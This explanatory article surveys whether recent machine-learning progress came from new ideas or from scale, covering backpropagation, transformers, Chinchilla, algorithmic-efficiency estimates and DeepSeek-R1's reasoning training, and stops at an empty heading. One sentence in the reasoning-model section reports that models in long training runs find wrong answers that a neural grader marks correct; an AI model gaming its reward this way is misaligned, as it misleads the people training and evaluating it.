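# Is recent progress in machine learning evolutionary or revolutionary, and what would animal-level general intelligence require?

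## What would make progress in machine learning revolutionary?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs get their behaviour from data or from trial and error, instead of following hand-written rules as older programs did. In little more than a decade, the field has gone from programs that label photographs to programs that work through hard problems in mathematics, coding and science. Researchers agree that this progress was fast, but disagree about whether engineers mostly enlarged and refined ideas that were already decades old or whether the ideas themselves changed. The answer affects what to expect next. If progress came mostly from old ideas and bigger computers, still bigger computers may bring more of it, but if each large step needed a new idea, the next step may have to wait for one that nobody has had yet.

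Some of the best-known people in machine learning also measure progress against animal intelligence. They think that systems able to write working software still lack something that a cat or a squirrel has.

### The main ideas and their ages

Almost every system in the dispute is an artificial neural network, a long calculation that simple units carry out in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer below, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and passes a number to the layer above. Training changes the weights, also called parameters, which store what the network has learned. *Learning to Play* (2026), a work on reinforcement learning and games, dates the perceptron, an early network of this kind, to 1958. Its inventor, Frank Rosenblatt, gave it one layer of weights and a rule that slightly adjusted them after each labelled example. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert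 showed that a single layer can only separate categories that a straight boundary divides, and they doubted that anyone would find a way to train several layers. According to Sejnowski's *The unreasonable effectiveness of deep learning in artificial intelligence* (2020), many researchers took this doubt as final and left the subject alone until the 1980s.

The way to train several layers is backpropagation. Training starts from random weights. The network receives an example, say a photograph, and produces an answer, and a formula turns the gap between that answer and the right one into a single number, the error L. Backpropagation then goes from the output layer down to the input and works out for every weight w, by the chain rule of calculus, how much L would change if w changed a little. Each weight then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

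w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η sets the size of the step, and training repeats the procedure over millions of examples. The method is practical because the backward pass through the layers takes about as much computation as the forward pass. Schmidhuber (2013), in *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013*, credits the first description of the efficient version to Seppo Linnainmaa in 1970, who did not mention neural networks. *A Decade of Deep Learning* (2024) gives the same date and adds that the field recognized its usefulness only later. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that the method could train networks with several layers, which is what "deep learning" means. MIT Technology Review's *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (2017) reports that it took another 26 years for computers to become powerful enough to take full advantage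 of the discovery.

The early successes used supervised learning, in which people label every example. Labels are expensive and carry little information. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021) point out in *Deep Learning for AI* that a label for one of N categories conveys at most log₂(N) bits on average, or about ten bits for a thousand categories. A video contains far more information. Self-supervised learning uses this information by training a network to fill in hidden parts of the data or predict what comes next, so nobody has to label anything. Rumelhart and colleagues tried this on toy strings of symbols in 1986, and Bengio's group tried it on real sentences around 2000. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained this way to predict the next piece of text, then trained further to be useful.

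Today's LLMs also rest on a younger idea, the transformer, which Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. For each position in a text, a transformer computes how well that position matches the others, converts these matches into weights that add up to 1, and mixes in information from the other positions in proportion to their weights. At the word "it", for instance, the noun that "it" refers to may get a large weight.

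Scaling means improving a model by giving it more data, parameters and compute (the number of arithmetic operations spent on training or running it) while keeping the method much the same. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and its successor, GPT-3, had 175 billion in 2020. Bengio and colleagues found the larger model's text noticeably better. GPT-3 also drew attention to in-context learning. A user could put a few worked examples of a new task into the input, and the model would continue the pattern with no change to its weights, although its basic training was in predicting text.

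The idea of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, is older than the perceptron. ACM, the computing society that gives the Turing Award, traces it to a proposal by Alan Turing in 1950 and a checkers program that Arthur Samuel wrote later that decade. Andrew Barto and his doctoral student Richard Sutton began to turn it into a general framework in the early 1980s. The large practical gains came in the past fifteen years, after researchers merged it with deep learning, as the HLF Foundation noted in *Congratulations to 2024 ACM A.M. Turing Award Recipients*. Its newest prominent use is the reasoning model, an LLM trained by reinforcement to work through a problem at length before answering. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers kept training larger models over the preceding year but also got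 significant gains from reasoning models.

### Three senses of the word

People who call all this revolutionary, or deny that it is, often mean different things.

Calling progress revolutionary may mean that new ideas displaced old ones. This is close to how the historian of science Thomas Kuhn used the word. For him, a revolution replaces a paradigm, the shared model solutions and standards within which a science ordinarily works. Bengio and colleagues apply the word "paradigm" to two traditions in AI. In one, researchers write down knowledge by hand as symbols and rules of inference. In the other, they write only a rule for changing a network's weights, and the network learns the rest from data. The field's move from symbols to networks is probably the best candidate for a revolution in ideas, though neural networks had been around since the 1950s.

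People who call progress revolutionary may instead mean that its pace broke from its trend. That claim depends on a measure of performance, a record of how it changed in the past, and a jump that no one would have expected from that record, regardless of novelty.

"Revolutionary" may also mean bringing abilities and effects that are new in kind. In *Evaluating revolutions in artificial intelligence from a human perspective*, a chapter written for the OECD, Forbus says a revolution happens when scientific progress and its application radically improve existing capabilities or create new ones, and these come into wide use and provide significant benefits. Stunts and laboratory demonstrations do not count. Forbus finds three such revolutions in progress: deep learning, knowledge graphs (very large stores of explicit facts, such as the one behind Google's search engine), and automated reasoning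 of the kind that checks software designs for bugs. This standard is much easier to meet than Kuhn's, and it allows a revolution to rest on old ideas. Forbus notes that conceptual advances can take decades to hone and may take off only when data and computing power allow.

AlexNet was revolutionary in its effect on computer vision, though its ideas were mostly old. It is the network with which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton won the 2012 ImageNet competition for labelling photographs. Bengio and colleagues call it basically a convolutional network of the kind that LeCun's group had been developing for many years, with a few novelties added. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights all over the image, so it can recognise an object wherever it appears. Computer-vision researchers dropped their hand-engineered methods for AlexNet almost at once.

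The pace of progress is harder to judge. AI Impacts, a research group that looks for sudden jumps in the history of technology, measured it in *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* (2020). Every team in 2010 and 2011 had mislabelled at least 25% of the pictures; AlexNet mislabelled 16.4%. This improvement equalled 3 years of progress at the earlier rate when measured by the raw error, 4 years by its logarithm and 6 years by its reciprocal. The last two scales are more sensible, since cutting the error from 50% to 49% is easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. All three figures fall short of the ten years that AI Impacts was looking for, and they rest on only two earlier competitions, which are weak evidence of a trend. Image recognition by deep networks clearly meets Forbus's standard, however, because it went into products that people use every day.

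### Why animals are the standard

Nobody has a definition of general intelligence that everyone accepts. *Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a paper on misconceptions about the field, says as much of intelligence itself, and then sets out the best-known formal attempt, by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

V is the reward that an agent π can expect to collect in environment μ, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. Simpler environments have a smaller K and count for more. An agent scores well by collecting high rewards in many environments. No one can run the test, because there are infinitely many environments and no general way to compute K, but it expresses the idea that intelligence is breadth of ability.

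Shevlin, Vold and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of machine intelligence*, express the same idea less formally, defining general intelligence as the ability to use one core set of mental resources on a wide range of tasks. A champion Go program can only play Go, while a crow may get food out of a puzzle it has never seen before. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (2021) treats generality as a matter of degree in humans, animals and machines. By contrast, *How Can the Current State of AI Guide Future Conversations* (2024) reports as common a definition modelled on people, which includes abstract thought and the grasp of complex ideas. An LLM may do rather well at these and a squirrel badly.

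Animal-level general intelligence here means one agent that learns unaided, keeps learning, controls a body and copes with new situations as an ordinary animal does. A system can have some of these abilities without the others. An LLM, for example, copes with many new situations in text, but it has no body and its weights normally stay fixed while people use it.

One reason to use animals as a benchmark is that they show flexible behaviour is possible without language or a data centre, and psychologists have spent a century devising tests for them. Another is that much of the progress towards human intelligence may lie among the animals. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) retells an argument for this by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI. People picture the step from mouse to chimpanzee as about equal to the step from an average person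 to Einstein, but measured by neurons or evolutionary work, the first step is immense and the second trivial. *Deepmind Plans for Rat-Level AI*, a forum post about the Google laboratory DeepMind, argues that quick success in building rat-level AI would suggest that general intelligence needs no undiscovered ingredient. Failure would be weaker evidence, since it might only mean that few people had tried.

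One weakness of this standard is that "animal" covers many levels of intelligence. Shevlin and colleagues also warn that an animal can fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested, such as poor impulse control. Finally, the ladder assumes that minds can be ranked in a single order, so it has no place for a machine that is far better than any animal at algebra but worse than a mouse at crossing a cluttered floor.

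### How the dispute took shape

By 2017, five years into the deep learning boom, doubts about the field's foundations had reached the general press. MIT Technology Review observed that nearly all of the advances traced back to backpropagation and suggested that the field might be at the end of a revolution rather than the beginning. In the same article, Hinton complained that most conferences consisted of minor variations. Other sceptics that year said that networks were good at grouping similar inputs, but that nobody knew how to make a machine form a concept, such as "man", that still applies when the format of the data changes. They argued that general intelligence would first require a conceptual breakthrough.

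Marcus (2018), a psychologist, listed ten limits of the approach in *Deep Learning* and thought its progress might soon stall. Most of the limits reflected one complaint, that networks can generalize between their training examples but not beyond them. For example, in a 1997 experiment, Marcus trained small networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, using only even numbers. The networks copied new even numbers correctly but failed on every odd one, turning 15 into 14, for instance. The last binary digit of an even number is always 0, so the networks had never been trained to output anything else there. Marcus wanted to supplement deep learning with other techniques, not abandon it.

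Parts of the list are now outdated. Marcus wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for learning an abstraction from a verbal definition, and gave the example of "schmister", a made-up word for a sister between the ages of 10 and 21. Current LLMs routinely do this through in-context learning. The complaint about sample efficiency, or how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill, has held up better. Forbus notes that even GPT-3 was trained on far more text than a person encounters in a lifetime.

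Shevlin and colleagues were more undecided in 2019. They judged that the most ingenious artificial systems fell far short of many animals, but allowed that bigger networks with more compute might be enough if minds work largely by association. They expected the following decade to settle the question.

Sejnowski, a neuroscientist who had worked with Hinton on early networks, also wrote in 2020 that "major breakthroughs will be needed", but his diagnosis was nearly the opposite of Marcus's. He thought deep learning had copied only one part of the brain, the cortex, and lacked the rest. The missing elements he named were the basal ganglia, which handle learning from reward; the cerebellum, which predicts what the senses will report after a movement; and sleep, during which the brain stores new memories without damaging old ones.

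In a November 2020 interview, *Deep learning is going to be able to do everything* (excerpted in Slashdot's *Deep Learning is Going To Be Able To Do Everything*), Hinton said that deep learning would suffice, but only after "quite a few conceptual breakthroughs", and gave the transformer as an example of one. He said a massive increase in scale would be necessary too. A year later, Bengio and colleagues named deficiencies that they thought scaling alone could not overcome, including the need for too many examples, weakness when conditions change, and difficulty with tasks that take a deliberate sequence of steps. Reasoning models have since made the most visible progress on the last of these.

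Supporters of scaling expect more compute, more data and steady refinement to provide most of what is missing. Others think deep learning will succeed only with several more inventions as important as the transformer. Marcus and those who agree with him would combine neural networks with other techniques, such as explicit symbols and rules. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a forum post, is the most pessimistic, arguing that LLMs have made no progress at all on six basic problems, including data efficiency and reliability. Sutton thinks the missing piece is continual learning, in which a model keeps updating its weights during use without destroying earlier knowledge. LeCun thinks it is a world model, an internal model that predicts what will happen next, including after an action. Some doubt that AI has to match a squirrel's intelligence before it can advance further.

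## How much of the progress came from new ideas and how much from scale?

Between 2014 and 2023, the compute used to train language models grew about a million-fold. Over the same years, researchers also changed the networks' design, the training methods and the training text. Because these changes happened together, it is hard to separate the contribution of new ideas from that of scale. Researchers usually estimate it by working out how much compute each idea saves.

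### Measuring ideas in compute

Suppose an old method needs compute C to reach a certain level of performance. The compute-equivalent gain of a new method, f(C), is how many times less compute it needs to get there:

performance of the new method with C / f(C) = performance of the old method with C

If the old method takes 10^20 arithmetic operations and the new one takes 10^19, the gain is 10. The gain depends on the amount of compute, C, because an idea may save a larger proportion of the compute in a huge training run than in a small one. Early estimates mostly used a single number for the gain at every scale.

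The best-known estimate of this kind comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and compared their errors in predicting standard test texts. Their starting point was a formula for how the error L falls as a network gets more parameters (N) and more training data (D):

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable, and the other constants come from fitting the formula to real models. Ho and colleagues then let each parameter and each word of training text count for more every year, and looked for the yearly increase that best matched the record. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so this increase can be converted into compute. They found that the compute needed for a given error halved about every eight months. The uncertainty is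 large. Their preprint gave a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months, and the published version gave a wider 90% interval of 2 to 22 months.

Extending the trend over 2014 to 2023 makes algorithms about 22,000 times more efficient, while raw compute grew a million-fold. Later papers often compare the same 22,000-fold gain with roughly ten-million-fold growth in compute, for 2012 to 2023. In a separate calculation, Ho and colleagues attributed 60–95% of the improvement in performance to scaling and 5–40% to algorithms.

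They themselves called the 22,000-fold figure a naive extrapolation. No comparison in their data showed even a 10,000-fold saving, and their method could not separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training text. Still, the figure became the one people tried to explain. If algorithms improved that much, it should be possible to name the ideas responsible.

### Taking the transformer apart

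Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to answer this question by experiment. They began with ablations, replacing one modern component of a network with its older equivalent and measuring how much more compute the network then needed to reach the same error. Their test network was a transformer with only 3.6 million parameters.

Most components made little difference. A newer formula for each unit's output gave a gain of 1.17, and a newer way of encoding each word's position in the text gave 1.44. Different schedules for shrinking the step size during training came within 5% of each other. Two changes helped more. AdamW, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight separately, gave a gain of 1.67 over plain gradient descent, and improving how the network keeps its internal numbers within a stable range gave 1.87.

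Multiplying such figures together exaggerates the total. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer, close to the 2017 original, by reverting four components at once. Based on the separate ablations, the modern version should have been 3.55 times more efficient, but the measured figure was only 1.33. They compare reverting a single component to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which would probably run worse than a Model T because the parts do not fit each other. Removing one component at a time therefore makes each look more important than it was.

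They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory), the standard network for text before 2017, which reads one piece of text at a time and keeps a running memory. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute. They combined this result with published estimates for three improvements they had not tested. These were a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, in which only a few parts of the network work on each piece of text, about 3 for better data, and 1.6 for better ways of cutting text into pieces. The four factors multiply to about 76, which is a factor of 290 short of 22,000.

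### Two ideas that gain from scale

The missing factor may lie in the assumption that a gain is the same at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers of 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 million to 20.5 million on the same web text, and fitted a curve to each family:

transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 · C^(−0.093)

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 · C^(−0.067)

The 1.9 is an estimate of the error that no model can remove. The small difference between the exponents matters more as compute grows. When the transformer's compute grows tenfold, the LSTM's has to grow by 10^(0.093/0.067), or about 24 times, to match its error. Each tenfold increase therefore multiplies the transformer's compute advantage by about 2.4. Within the range of the experiments, that advantage rose from 7.9 times at a high error to 29 times at a lower one. The retro transformer's exponent was 0.089, close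 to the modern one's, so the small improvements since 2017 seem to save about the same proportion of compute at every scale.

The other idea that helps more at larger scale is a correction to how developers divide compute between model size and training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into a bigger network. With ten times the compute, a developer would use about 5.4 times the parameters but only 1.9 times the text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that both should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each for the same increase, and trained a model called Chinchilla to show it. Kaplan's group had worked with small networks and left some of the parameters out of the count. Their recipe wastes little compute at the sizes they studied, but the waste grows as models get larger.

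Gundlach and colleagues extended both curves to the training budgets of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 operations. There the switch from LSTMs to transformers gives a gain of 352, the Chinchilla correction 3.7 and everything else 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. Because gains multiply, their shares of the total have to be worked out in logarithms:

(log 352 + log 3.7) / log 3,360 = (2.55 + 0.57) / 3.53 ≈ 0.88

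The two ideas make up 88% of the total on this scale, and the transformer alone makes up 72%. That still leaves a gap of 6.5 times between 3,360 and 22,000. Better data, errors in the curves, or many small innovations that nobody tested could explain some of it.

### How an old idea can look like steady progress

If researchers had stopped having new ideas after inventing the transformer in 2017 but kept buying more computers, each year's transformer would still have been larger than the last and further ahead of an LSTM. Anyone measuring progress against the LSTM would have recorded substantial algorithmic improvement every year, even though the algorithm never changed.

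A yearly rate of algorithmic progress means little unless one knows the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers whose compute grows as it did historically. The models' efficiency gain over the LSTM rises by 63% a year, but their gain over an ordinary modern transformer stays at a factor of 2, so its growth rate is zero.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses an earlier version of Gundlach's figures to show how much of the measured progress depended on rising compute. Efficiency improved 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as compute rose along its historical path, but only 155-fold with compute held at 10^18 operations. Nearly all of that smaller gain still came from the transformer.

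Forethought also thinks Gundlach may have put too little weight on scale. Two studies of mixture-of-experts designs found gains that grow with compute. One estimated a 7-fold gain at 10^22 operations, and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20. These estimates differ a lot, but either would make mixture-of-experts, the largest of the improvements Gundlach called "small", a third scale-dependent idea.

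None of this proves that ideas need growing compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past gains favoured large runs but points out that researchers may have found such ideas because compute was growing. They had little reason to look for an algorithm that would make ever better use of a fixed budget. If budgets stopped growing, they might start looking, but it is hard to guess what they would find based on a period when budgets grew several-fold a year.

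### From 29 million parameters to the frontier

The obvious weakness of Gundlach's result is that the experiments were small. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters, while GPT-3 had about 6,000 times as many. In February 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, published Anson Ho's review of the subject, *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Ho, who was also lead author of the 22,000 estimate, finds the case for scale-dependence fairly persuasive but notes that the curves are extrapolated about five orders of magnitude of compute beyond the data.

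A small error in an exponent becomes a large error in the total over that distance. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by increasing and decreasing the difference between the two exponents by 25%, while keeping the curves fixed at 10^16 operations, where they had measurements. The total then ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they also let the curves shift at that point, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The transformer and Chinchilla accounted for most of the gain in every case, so the estimate of their share is more reliable than the estimate of the total.

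The LSTM may also have been at an unfair disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers and hardly any time on large LSTMs. A method can look worse than it is when few people have worked on it. Plain gradient descent, for example, looked hopeless for training transformers until researchers found settings that closed most of the performance gap. On the other hand, the experiments used passages of only 128 tokens, and transformers may do relatively better on long ones.

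At the scale of 2017, the curves put the transformer's gain at about 77, which can be partly checked against other estimates. Others had estimated 20 to 50 at about 10^19 operations, and 61 on a translation test. Ho and colleagues had found only 7.2, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7, but they assumed a nearly constant gain. So 77 is somewhat high. The 352 can't be checked this way, because nobody has trained an LSTM with anything like the compute of a 2023 model.

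Evidence from full-sized models also supports the importance of scale. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed the scores of 809 LLMs released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. Field-wide improvements were worth a 7.5-fold increase in compute. Over the same period, the compute behind the best-scoring model grew nearly 5,000-fold, which Mertens and colleagues calculate can account for the entire rise in the top score.

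New ideas mattered much more below the frontier. Among the major developers, the compute needed for a modest score on the same exam fell 50-fold. A single yearly rate for the whole field obscures this difference, as well as the wide variation in efficiency within companies. After adjusting for release date, a company's models near the top of the range were about 41 times as compute-efficient as those near the bottom.

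### What else improved

A more detailed breakdown comes from Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post by a researcher who expects a different kind of AI to overtake LLMs. Byrnes accepts the transformer and Chinchilla as large steps, and guesses that all other improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 come to less than 10 times in total, or about 30% a year. Other work went into different things:

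- Long inputs. The original transformer needed too much memory to handle long documents efficiently. Later versions fixed this, which Byrnes considers very important but cannot put a number on.
- Engineering for particular chips. This can speed up a careless early program perhaps 20 times, but it has a ceiling, because nobody can use more than 100% of a chip.
- Data, including text that experts write for the purpose and distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one.
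- Changes that add abilities and do not simply save compute, such as training on human feedback, image input and reasoning (which Epoch AI's index page *AI software progress* rates as big an improvement as the transformer on some benchmarks).

Byrnes checked the breakdown against nanochat, a small open LLM by Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, so the cost fell about 600-fold in seven years. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, engineering for 2.5 and better data for 8, which multiply to 600. He chose these guesses to fit the total, so they show only that the breakdown is possible.

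The claim that data played a large role has better support. Beren Millidge argued for it in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), and Dwarkesh Patel and Han tested it in *pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text. They trained models on many combinations of the two, with up to 10^19 operations, and tested them on fairly easy questions. Replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 one gave a gain of 3.7, while replacing the text gave a gain of 12.0. The 2019 collection held only web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for, while the builders of the 2025 collection searched far more of the web and used a trained program to pick out text that improves models.

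Patel and Han regard these two gains as mostly independent, because adding an effect for the recipe to one for the data explains 88% of the variation in scores. Measured in compute, however, the gains overlap. Changing both together improved efficiency by 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years, while multiplying the separate gains of 3.7 and 12.0 would give 44 times. Gundlach's components showed the same kind of shortfall.

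Gundlach's experiments could not have detected this effect of data, since every model was trained on the same text. But 12.0 may be too high for the largest models. Junk text hurts a small network more because it takes up scarce capacity, while a large network has room for nearly everything. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped less as compute grew, until it was best not to filter at all. Changes to the training recipe may help more at the frontier than in these experiments, because many of them keep very large training runs from breaking down. Patel and Han think this was the main contribution of those changes.

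Millidge emphasized data but saw signs in 2025 that algorithms were starting to matter more again. Millidge cited reinforcement learning, new network designs at DeepSeek and Google, and Muon, an optimizer that was beginning to displace AdamW.

### The dispute over yearly rates

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the case for many compounding improvements in a 2025 passage that Byrnes quotes. Amodei writes that leading companies regularly find "compute multipliers", often of about 1.2, sometimes 2, and occasionally 10. Small multipliers are enough if there are many of them. Eight multipliers of 1.2 compound to 4.3, and Amodei's guess for the current yearly rate is about 4.

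Byrnes doubts this because it would seem to imply a gain of at least 3,000 times in seven years, even allowing for a slower start, and suspects that some of the claimed gain is double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, but problems connecting them cut the share of their capacity that it can use from 60% to 40%. Its engineers then restore the share to 60%. If the company records that repair as an algorithmic gain of 1.5 times and also records all the new chips as extra compute, it has counted part of the same improvement twice.

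Amodei has seen a great deal of unpublished work, and Byrnes admits to having no experience of training LLMs. But the retro transformer gives an independent reason for caution. Multiplying its separate ablation results gave a total of 3.55, when the true figure was 1.33. A company that tests its multipliers one at a time and multiplies the results will probably overstate the total too.

In Epoch AI's review, Ho's best guess is 10 times a year, which is higher than Amodei's figure and includes the training that follows pretraining. Ho bases this partly on the rapid progress found by several different methods, and partly on a direct comparison of two OpenAI models. gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scored far better on a general knowledge exam, which implies a gain of 2 to 5 times a year. Yet Ho does not believe that new algorithms could explain a rate of 10, because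 that would amount to a factor of a million over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, and the two networks are not that different. Ho therefore attributes much of the gain to better data and to old ideas that help more at larger scale, and leans towards data for the most recent year, when models improved without much growth in training compute.

The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). It measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model's score falls. This is a fair way to measure how fast models that use less compute catch up, but a poor way to measure invention, because many small models learn from larger ones and the usual compute counts leave out the larger model's training. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher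 model's ability with 3% of the training compute.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) pooled four estimates of efficiency gains, giving most attention to the compute needed to run a model at a fixed level of performance. The pooled estimate was a gain of about 2.5 times a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5.

| Source | What the rate covers | Gain per year |
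|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Core algorithm since 2018, without the transformer and Chinchilla | about 1.3× |
| Patel and Han | Model recipes and public data, 2019–2025, small runs | 1.57× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Known innovations to 2023, against an LSTM | about 2.1× |
| Tadepalli | Pooled estimate, mainly for running models | about 2.5× |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | about 3× |
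| Amodei | Improvements at leading companies, 2025 | about 4× |
| Epoch AI | All training, including after pretraining | about 10× (2–50×) |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier scores, 2023–2025 | 16–60× |

Much, but not all, of the spread in estimates comes from measuring different things. Ho's 2024 method, for instance, treats all laboratories as equally good at any given date. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this could badly distort the result, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Tadepalli finds that published rates still differ by about a factor of ten.

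### Few large ideas or many small ones

The evidence suggests that progress in network design came mostly from a few large ideas. The transformer improved efficiency far more than any other change that researchers have measured, followed distantly by Chinchilla and perhaps mixture-of-experts. The many adjustments in between added little, even together. Progress in data looks more gradual, with years of better collecting and filtering adding up to a large gain and no single step as important as the transformer.

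Dividing the credit between ideas and scale is harder, because the transformer's gain depends on both. If the 352-fold figure is even roughly right, developers without the transformer would have needed hundreds of times more compute to build the models of 2023. But if compute hadn't grown after 2017, the gain would have stayed close to the roughly 77-fold figure that the same curves give for that year. Much of what looked like steady invention after 2017 was probably the transformer's benefit growing as developers used more compute.

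This also makes the next large idea hard to recognise. In Gundlach's smallest runs, the transformer's advantage was less than tenfold, and a similar idea today might show no advantage until someone risks a large training run on it.

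## Did reasoning models begin a new paradigm?

The reasoning model is the strongest candidate for another large idea since the transformer. OpenAI introduced the first one, o1, in 2024, and other leading developers soon followed. These models are still transformers that begin by learning to predict text. They differ from earlier models in a later stage of training, in which they practise on problems whose answers a computer can check.

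### Training on problems with checkable answers

The Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It began with a base model, meaning an LLM before any reinforcement learning, and repeated four steps 10,400 times:

1. The model receives 32 problems, such as competition questions in mathematics, with an instruction to write out its reasoning before it answers.
2. It makes 16 attempts at each problem. The attempts differ because an LLM chooses each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random.
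3. A simple program marks the attempts. In mathematics it compares the final answer with the known one, and in coding it runs the submitted program on test cases. Nobody marks the reasoning.
4. The training algorithm changes the weights so that the better attempts at each problem become more likely and the worse ones less likely.

To decide which attempts are better, the algorithm compares each attempt's reward r with the rewards of the other attempts at the same problem:

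A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and two are right. A right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, so the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right attempt scores (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one scores (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The algorithm raises the probability of every token in the two right attempts in proportion to 1.73, and lowers it for every token in the other six in proportion to 0.58. If only one attempt had been right, it would have scored +2.65, so the algorithm reinforces rare successes more strongly. But if all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem.

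Two safeguards keep changes to the model small. One limits how much a single update can gain by changing an attempt's probability, and the other penalises the model for drifting far from a recent copy of itself. DeepSeek also rewarded the model for putting its reasoning and answer in the right places.

The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students, and overtook the average human competitor. During training, its answers grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried alternative approaches. At one point it suddenly began using the word "wait" more often. It also mixed English and Chinese within answers, so DeepSeek trained the final R1 on examples of readable reasoning as well.

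For these problems, DeepSeek chose not to grade answers with a second neural network, because a model in a long training run tends to find wrong answers that such a network grades as correct. This is one reason the method works best in mathematics and programming, where simple rules can check the answers. Developers can also let a trained model think for longer. A member of the OpenAI team that prepared a model for the International Mathematical Olympiad told Scientific American that extending its thinking time to hours "gave surprising gains".

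### Did progress speed up?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, tested whether progress broke from its earlier trend. It used four measures:

- Epoch's own index, which combines many benchmarks.
- The time horizon calculated by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models. This is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time.
- An index of several mathematics tests.
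- WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that a model must solve by writing code.

Epoch fitted eight curves to each record. The slowest was a single straight line and the fastest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. To avoid rewarding curves that only fit past data, Epoch fitted each one to the earlier data and tested its predictions, mainly for the next six months.

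On the first three measures, a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fit best overall. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. (Epoch took the logarithm of METR's time horizon, so a straight line there means exponential growth.) Several other accelerating curves fit individual measures about as well, so the evidence that progress sped up is stronger than the evidence for any particular rate. The cause is also somewhat uncertain, because developers began using more reinforcement learning, longer thinking and written-out reasoning within the same few months.

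WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its data best. It allows a model only five submissions and no outside tools, a setting that recent training had not focused on. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real break could be hard to detect. Still, the result fits Epoch's main caution that the three measures that did accelerate consist largely of programming and mathematics, where developers worked hardest and computers can mark the answers.

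In an earlier analysis, written almost a year after o1 appeared, Epoch AI estimated the compute-equivalent gain from reasoning training. It fitted a curve relating the training compute of OpenAI's models to their test scores, then used the curve to estimate how much more compute GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, would have needed to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much. Across several tests and pairs of models, the central estimate was around 10 times, with a range from 1 to 100. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the compute.

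However, part of this gain comes from using more compute when the model runs. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 10 to 20 times as many tokens with extended thinking. Epoch attributed roughly half the gain in the Claude models to training and half to longer thinking. Epoch had to guess which older model each reasoning model came from, and it ignored other improvements made at the same time.

Epoch thought the gain was plausibly larger than the transformer's, at least on these tests, but the comparison is shaky. Gundlach's estimate for the transformer at the scale of 2023 was in the hundreds, and it came from errors in predicting text, not from exam scores. About 10% of the benchmarks Epoch examined showed essentially no benefit from reasoning. Reasoning hardly helped on a test of guessing where a photograph was taken, or on one of writing fiction.

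### New abilities or old ones?

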